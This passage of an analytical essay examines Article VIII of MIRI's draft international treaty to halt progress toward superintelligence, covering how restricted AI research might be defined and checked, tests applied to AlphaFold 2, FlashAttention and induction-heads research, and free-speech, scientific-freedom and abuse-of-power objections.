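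The draft exempts work on specific applications that does not advance general abilities, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. Scher and colleagues also mention self-driving cars. People could keep using existing models, such as current versions of ChatGPT, on monitored chips. The international body could also authorise some specialised training runs for medicine or narrow safety work.

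Article VIII does not define exactly where an application ends and general research begins. Scher has said publicly that the authors did not have good answers about what the article's details should be, and that he might spend a couple of months working on them. The draft gives the task to a Research Controls division, which would have a representative from each country and could redefine the categories as AI changes. MIRI explains that members of the agreement's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could veto the division's changes.

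How much research such a rule restricts would depend heavily on its exact wording. One version, *Article VIII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts any improvement to the methods behind the most advanced models that makes them more capable or makes AI more efficient to develop or use. It drops the words "significantly" and "dramatically", covers all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and has no exemption for applications. Even research that slightly lowers the cost of running an advanced model could be restricted under it.

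Scher and colleagues mainly cite the secrecy of nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, but they also mention the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the US government forbid inventors to publish or even use an invention described in a patent application. Officials have issued hundreds of these secrecy orders for cryptography. A patent examiner sees a finished, precisely described invention, but the Research Controls division would have to judge what an unfinished line of research might lead to.

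### Checking papers and securing old methods

Scher's 2026 paper examines how countries could check that others were obeying such a ban. He lists 28 measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and software that reads a laboratory's code. He deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should restrict. That is a reasonable way to divide the problem, but many of the measures depend on the answer. Software, for example, cannot identify prohibited code until someone has decided what to prohibit, although a whistleblower can report a secret data centre without that decision.

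Under two of the measures, the organisations and people most able to do restricted research would register their plans for review before starting and submit their results for review before publishing. Scher suggests automatic screening to keep delays short. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make deliberate ones easier to prove, because a researcher who departed from the registered plan could not easily claim to have misunderstood the rules. Some computer scientists write their code in public as they go, and those working in sensitive areas would have to stop doing so.

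The system resembles the committee that Gregory Breit ran for papers on fission, but Breit's reviewers handled one small subject. An automatic screen for AI papers would raise many false alarms. Suppose researchers submit 20,000 papers a year, of which 200 contain restricted work, and the screen correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would catch 190 restricted papers and miss ten. It would also flag 990 harmless papers, so reviewers would clear about five harmless papers for every restricted one they found. They could correct the false alarms after some delay, but nobody could recall the ten missed papers once they were published.

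Scher also proposes securing the algorithms and data that leading developers already have. If these companies neither published nor leaked their methods, a secret project would have to start from what the open-source community knows, which Scher thinks is perhaps several months behind. Security would delay the project at the start, but others still could not tell whether it had since made progress of its own. Scher concedes that algorithmic secrets are often small and hard to protect, as RAND also found.

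Inspectors could also make stolen or secret ideas less useful by reviewing the code for training runs in monitored data centres and rejecting any run that used an unfamiliar method relevant to advanced AI. This would work best for ideas that help only at large scale, because a hidden laboratory with a few chips could not exploit them. It would not prevent training in a data centre that inspectors had not found, which Scher considers the hardest problem. That problem would get worse if AI could do the research, because a secret project would then need chips but no expert staff who might reveal it.

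Scher expects a ban to work mostly by discouraging people. He informally estimates that work on advanced AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once it became illegal, because investors would leave, most researchers obey the law, and researchers want to publish and have colleagues respect their work. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and a government that believed ASI would give it a decisive advantage might not be discouraged.

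### Three tests and three papers

After MIRI released the draft, a commentator who welcomed it suggested several tests for separating AGI research from other AI work. The commentator offered them as rough ideas to prompt better ones, and Scher called them a reasonable first pass. Three of them are specific enough to try on published research:

- **Declared task.** Researchers must name a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact. A task as broad as predicting text is not allowed.
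- **Domain knowledge.** Researchers must show, by removing parts of the system, that it depends on specialist knowledge of its subject.
- **Copying.** A system is not allowed if other researchers can move it to a different subject and it still works well.

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. It is useful for drug discovery, so Article VIII should allow it. It passes the declared-task test easily. It also depends on knowledge of biology, because it compares a protein with related ones from other species. DeepMind found that accuracy fell substantially when the system had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. The whole system would not work on English text, so it passes the copying test too, at least if the regulator chooses a subject that far from biology. But researchers have adapted similar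 designs to RNA, another biological molecule, which a strict regulator might count as a different subject.

FlashAttention, published by Tri Dao and colleagues in 2022, is a faster way to calculate attention in a transformer. For a text of 8,192 tokens, one attention calculation produces a table of about 67 million scores. Standard programs wrote this table to the chip's large, slow memory and then read it back. FlashAttention gets the same result without ever storing the whole table, by working through it in small blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory. It makes general-purpose models cheaper to train, so it is the kind of work that Article VIII seems meant to restrict.

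Even here the draft's wording leaves room for argument, because whether a saving is "dramatic" depends on which program the regulator uses for comparison. FlashAttention trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as one widely used program, but trained BERT, an older model, only 15% faster than the existing speed record. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the larger speedup equals a year of progress and the smaller one about six weeks.

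FlashAttention would pass the declared-task test, because calculating attention with fewer memory reads and writes is a very narrow task. It would probably pass the domain-knowledge test too, because its speedup depends on detailed knowledge of graphics chips. But a regulator could take "domain" to mean the subject of the data, and FlashAttention would then fail because it needs no knowledge of that subject. The copying test is the only one it clearly fails, since it works in transformers for text, images or proteins.

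The interpretability paper is Olsson and colleagues' study of induction heads, the parts of a transformer that copy earlier patterns in a text. A treaty meant to gain time for safety research should probably allow it. But the models in the study predict text, which the declared-task test treats as too broad. Olsson and colleagues could avoid this by declaring a different task, such as explaining how models copy. The paper fails the other two tests because its findings need no specialist knowledge of any subject and researchers can apply the same analysis to transformers trained on other kinds of data.

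| Work | Likely aim of Article VIII | Declared task | Domain knowledge | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow, unless RNA counts as a different subject |
| FlashAttention | Restrict, if the saving is large enough | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong), if chips count as a domain | Restrict |
| Induction heads | Allow | Restrict (wrong), unless the authors declare a narrower task | Restrict (wrong) | Restrict (wrong) |

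Combining the tests does not solve the problem. If work must pass all three, the regulator blocks FlashAttention but also the induction-heads paper. If work need pass only one, the regulator allows FlashAttention, and whether it allows the induction-heads paper depends on how its authors describe their task. The best simple rule for these examples is the copying test with a separate exemption for interpretability. But that exemption would have allowed the research that helped Fu and colleagues design H3, a competitor to the transformer.

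Part of the problem is that the commentator wrote the tests for complete AI systems, but FlashAttention is a component and the induction-heads paper is an explanation. Much of what machine learning researchers publish is one or the other, so a useful rule would have to handle both. Three papers are too few to show how often the tests would fail overall, but they do show that authors could change a test's result by describing the same work differently.

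### Free speech

In the United States, a ban on publishing research would face a serious constitutional objection. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that classifying AI research would lead to a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the government blocks speech before it happens. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. To justify one, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

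That standard suits a single document with an obvious use better than research whose danger accumulates over many papers. A lawyer would struggle to show that one paper that brings AGI forward by a few weeks would cause immediate damage. Mark and Scher admit that courts have not yet seen AI cause destruction like that of nuclear weapons. They argue that a law should therefore restrict only work for which there is hard evidence of danger, and should justify each restriction explicitly. Such a law would be easier to defend than Article VIII but would leave out much of the research that MIRI wants to stop. A treaty would not remove the obstacle, because American courts do not let treaties override the Constitution.

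Vague wording would create another problem. In 1981 the Justice Department reviewed a plan to license exports of technical data to foreigners. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (Knight First Amendment Institute), found it considerably likely that courts would strike down the plan for restricting too much speech, and said opponents could also challenge it as vague. Article VIII's phrase "materially advance toward ASI" is open to the same criticism, since nobody agrees on which research would do that.

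In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), Mark and Scher say they think the government could restrict models more easily than papers, because the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not a model's parameters. Even if it protected both, they think a licensing system for models could still be constitutional if it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal to a court, and if the government had to justify each refusal. Mark did most of the work under Scher's supervision, and MIRI notes that the subject is outside its team's expertise, so the analysis is a starting point.

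### Scientific freedom

Scientists can object that Article VIII would ban useful knowledge along with dangerous knowledge. A method that makes general models cheaper to train might also help a hospital build a diagnostic tool, but the ban would stop students from learning it even for that purpose. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that no halt can last without it. They hope that a narrow rule would do negligible harm outside AI, though it might have to be fairly broad within AI.

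This reply is persuasive only to people who already think ASI is likely to be catastrophic and fairly close. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that safety research needs steadily better models to study, would consider the losses large and certain and the benefit doubtful. The unclear boundary makes the losses larger, because a cautious university would tell its staff to avoid anything close to it. Scher acknowledged in a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

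Under the draft, countries could also interview people who used to work on restricted subjects, track where they work, and place auditors in their organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so the number of people monitored would depend on how broadly governments applied these measures. Countries would have to impose penalties severe enough to deter violations. A footnote suggests exploring whether deliberately trying to build ASI at humanity's expense could be a crime against humanity.

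Scher and colleagues also propose incentives. They point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would not sell their skills. A similar programme could make a ban fairer to people who had broken no law when they chose their careers, but it would be expensive, since the best AI researchers earn far more than weapons scientists did.

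### Abuse of power

A government with the power to decide which research is dangerous could use that power against its critics. EFF, the digital-rights group that supported Daniel Bernstein in the 1990s, sees the June order against Anthropic as a warning of this. It argues that the administration had already punished the company for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous killing and domestic spying. It also notes that rival models with similar abilities to attack software were subject only to voluntary testing. The administration said it was worried about people using Anthropic's models to find and exploit software flaws. EFF accepts that cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited rules, but considers export controls especially open to abuse when the government imposes them on its own and without clear standards.

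Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company builds an ASI that obeys it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They say narrow powers, openness and oversight by several countries could limit abuse of the treaty. In his 2026 paper, Scher lists more specific dangers: political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. He considers whistleblowing schemes fairly safe but thinks some of the other measures would need extremely careful design.

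The comparison with a company that controls ASI is strong if ASI is close. If it is decades away, governments would gain new powers over researchers long before those powers prevented anything. The proposed safeguards also conflict with other parts of the draft. It is hard to keep powers narrow when a committee can redefine restricted research whenever AI changes. Oversight by several countries would at first mean oversight by two, and each might let the other silence an inconvenient scientist.

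The committee could also become too lenient. Companies would have billions of dollars at stake in each decision, and governments would want exceptions for their own projects. Few outsiders could judge whether a technical definition was sound, so the committee could weaken the ban one exemption at a time while appearing to enforce it.
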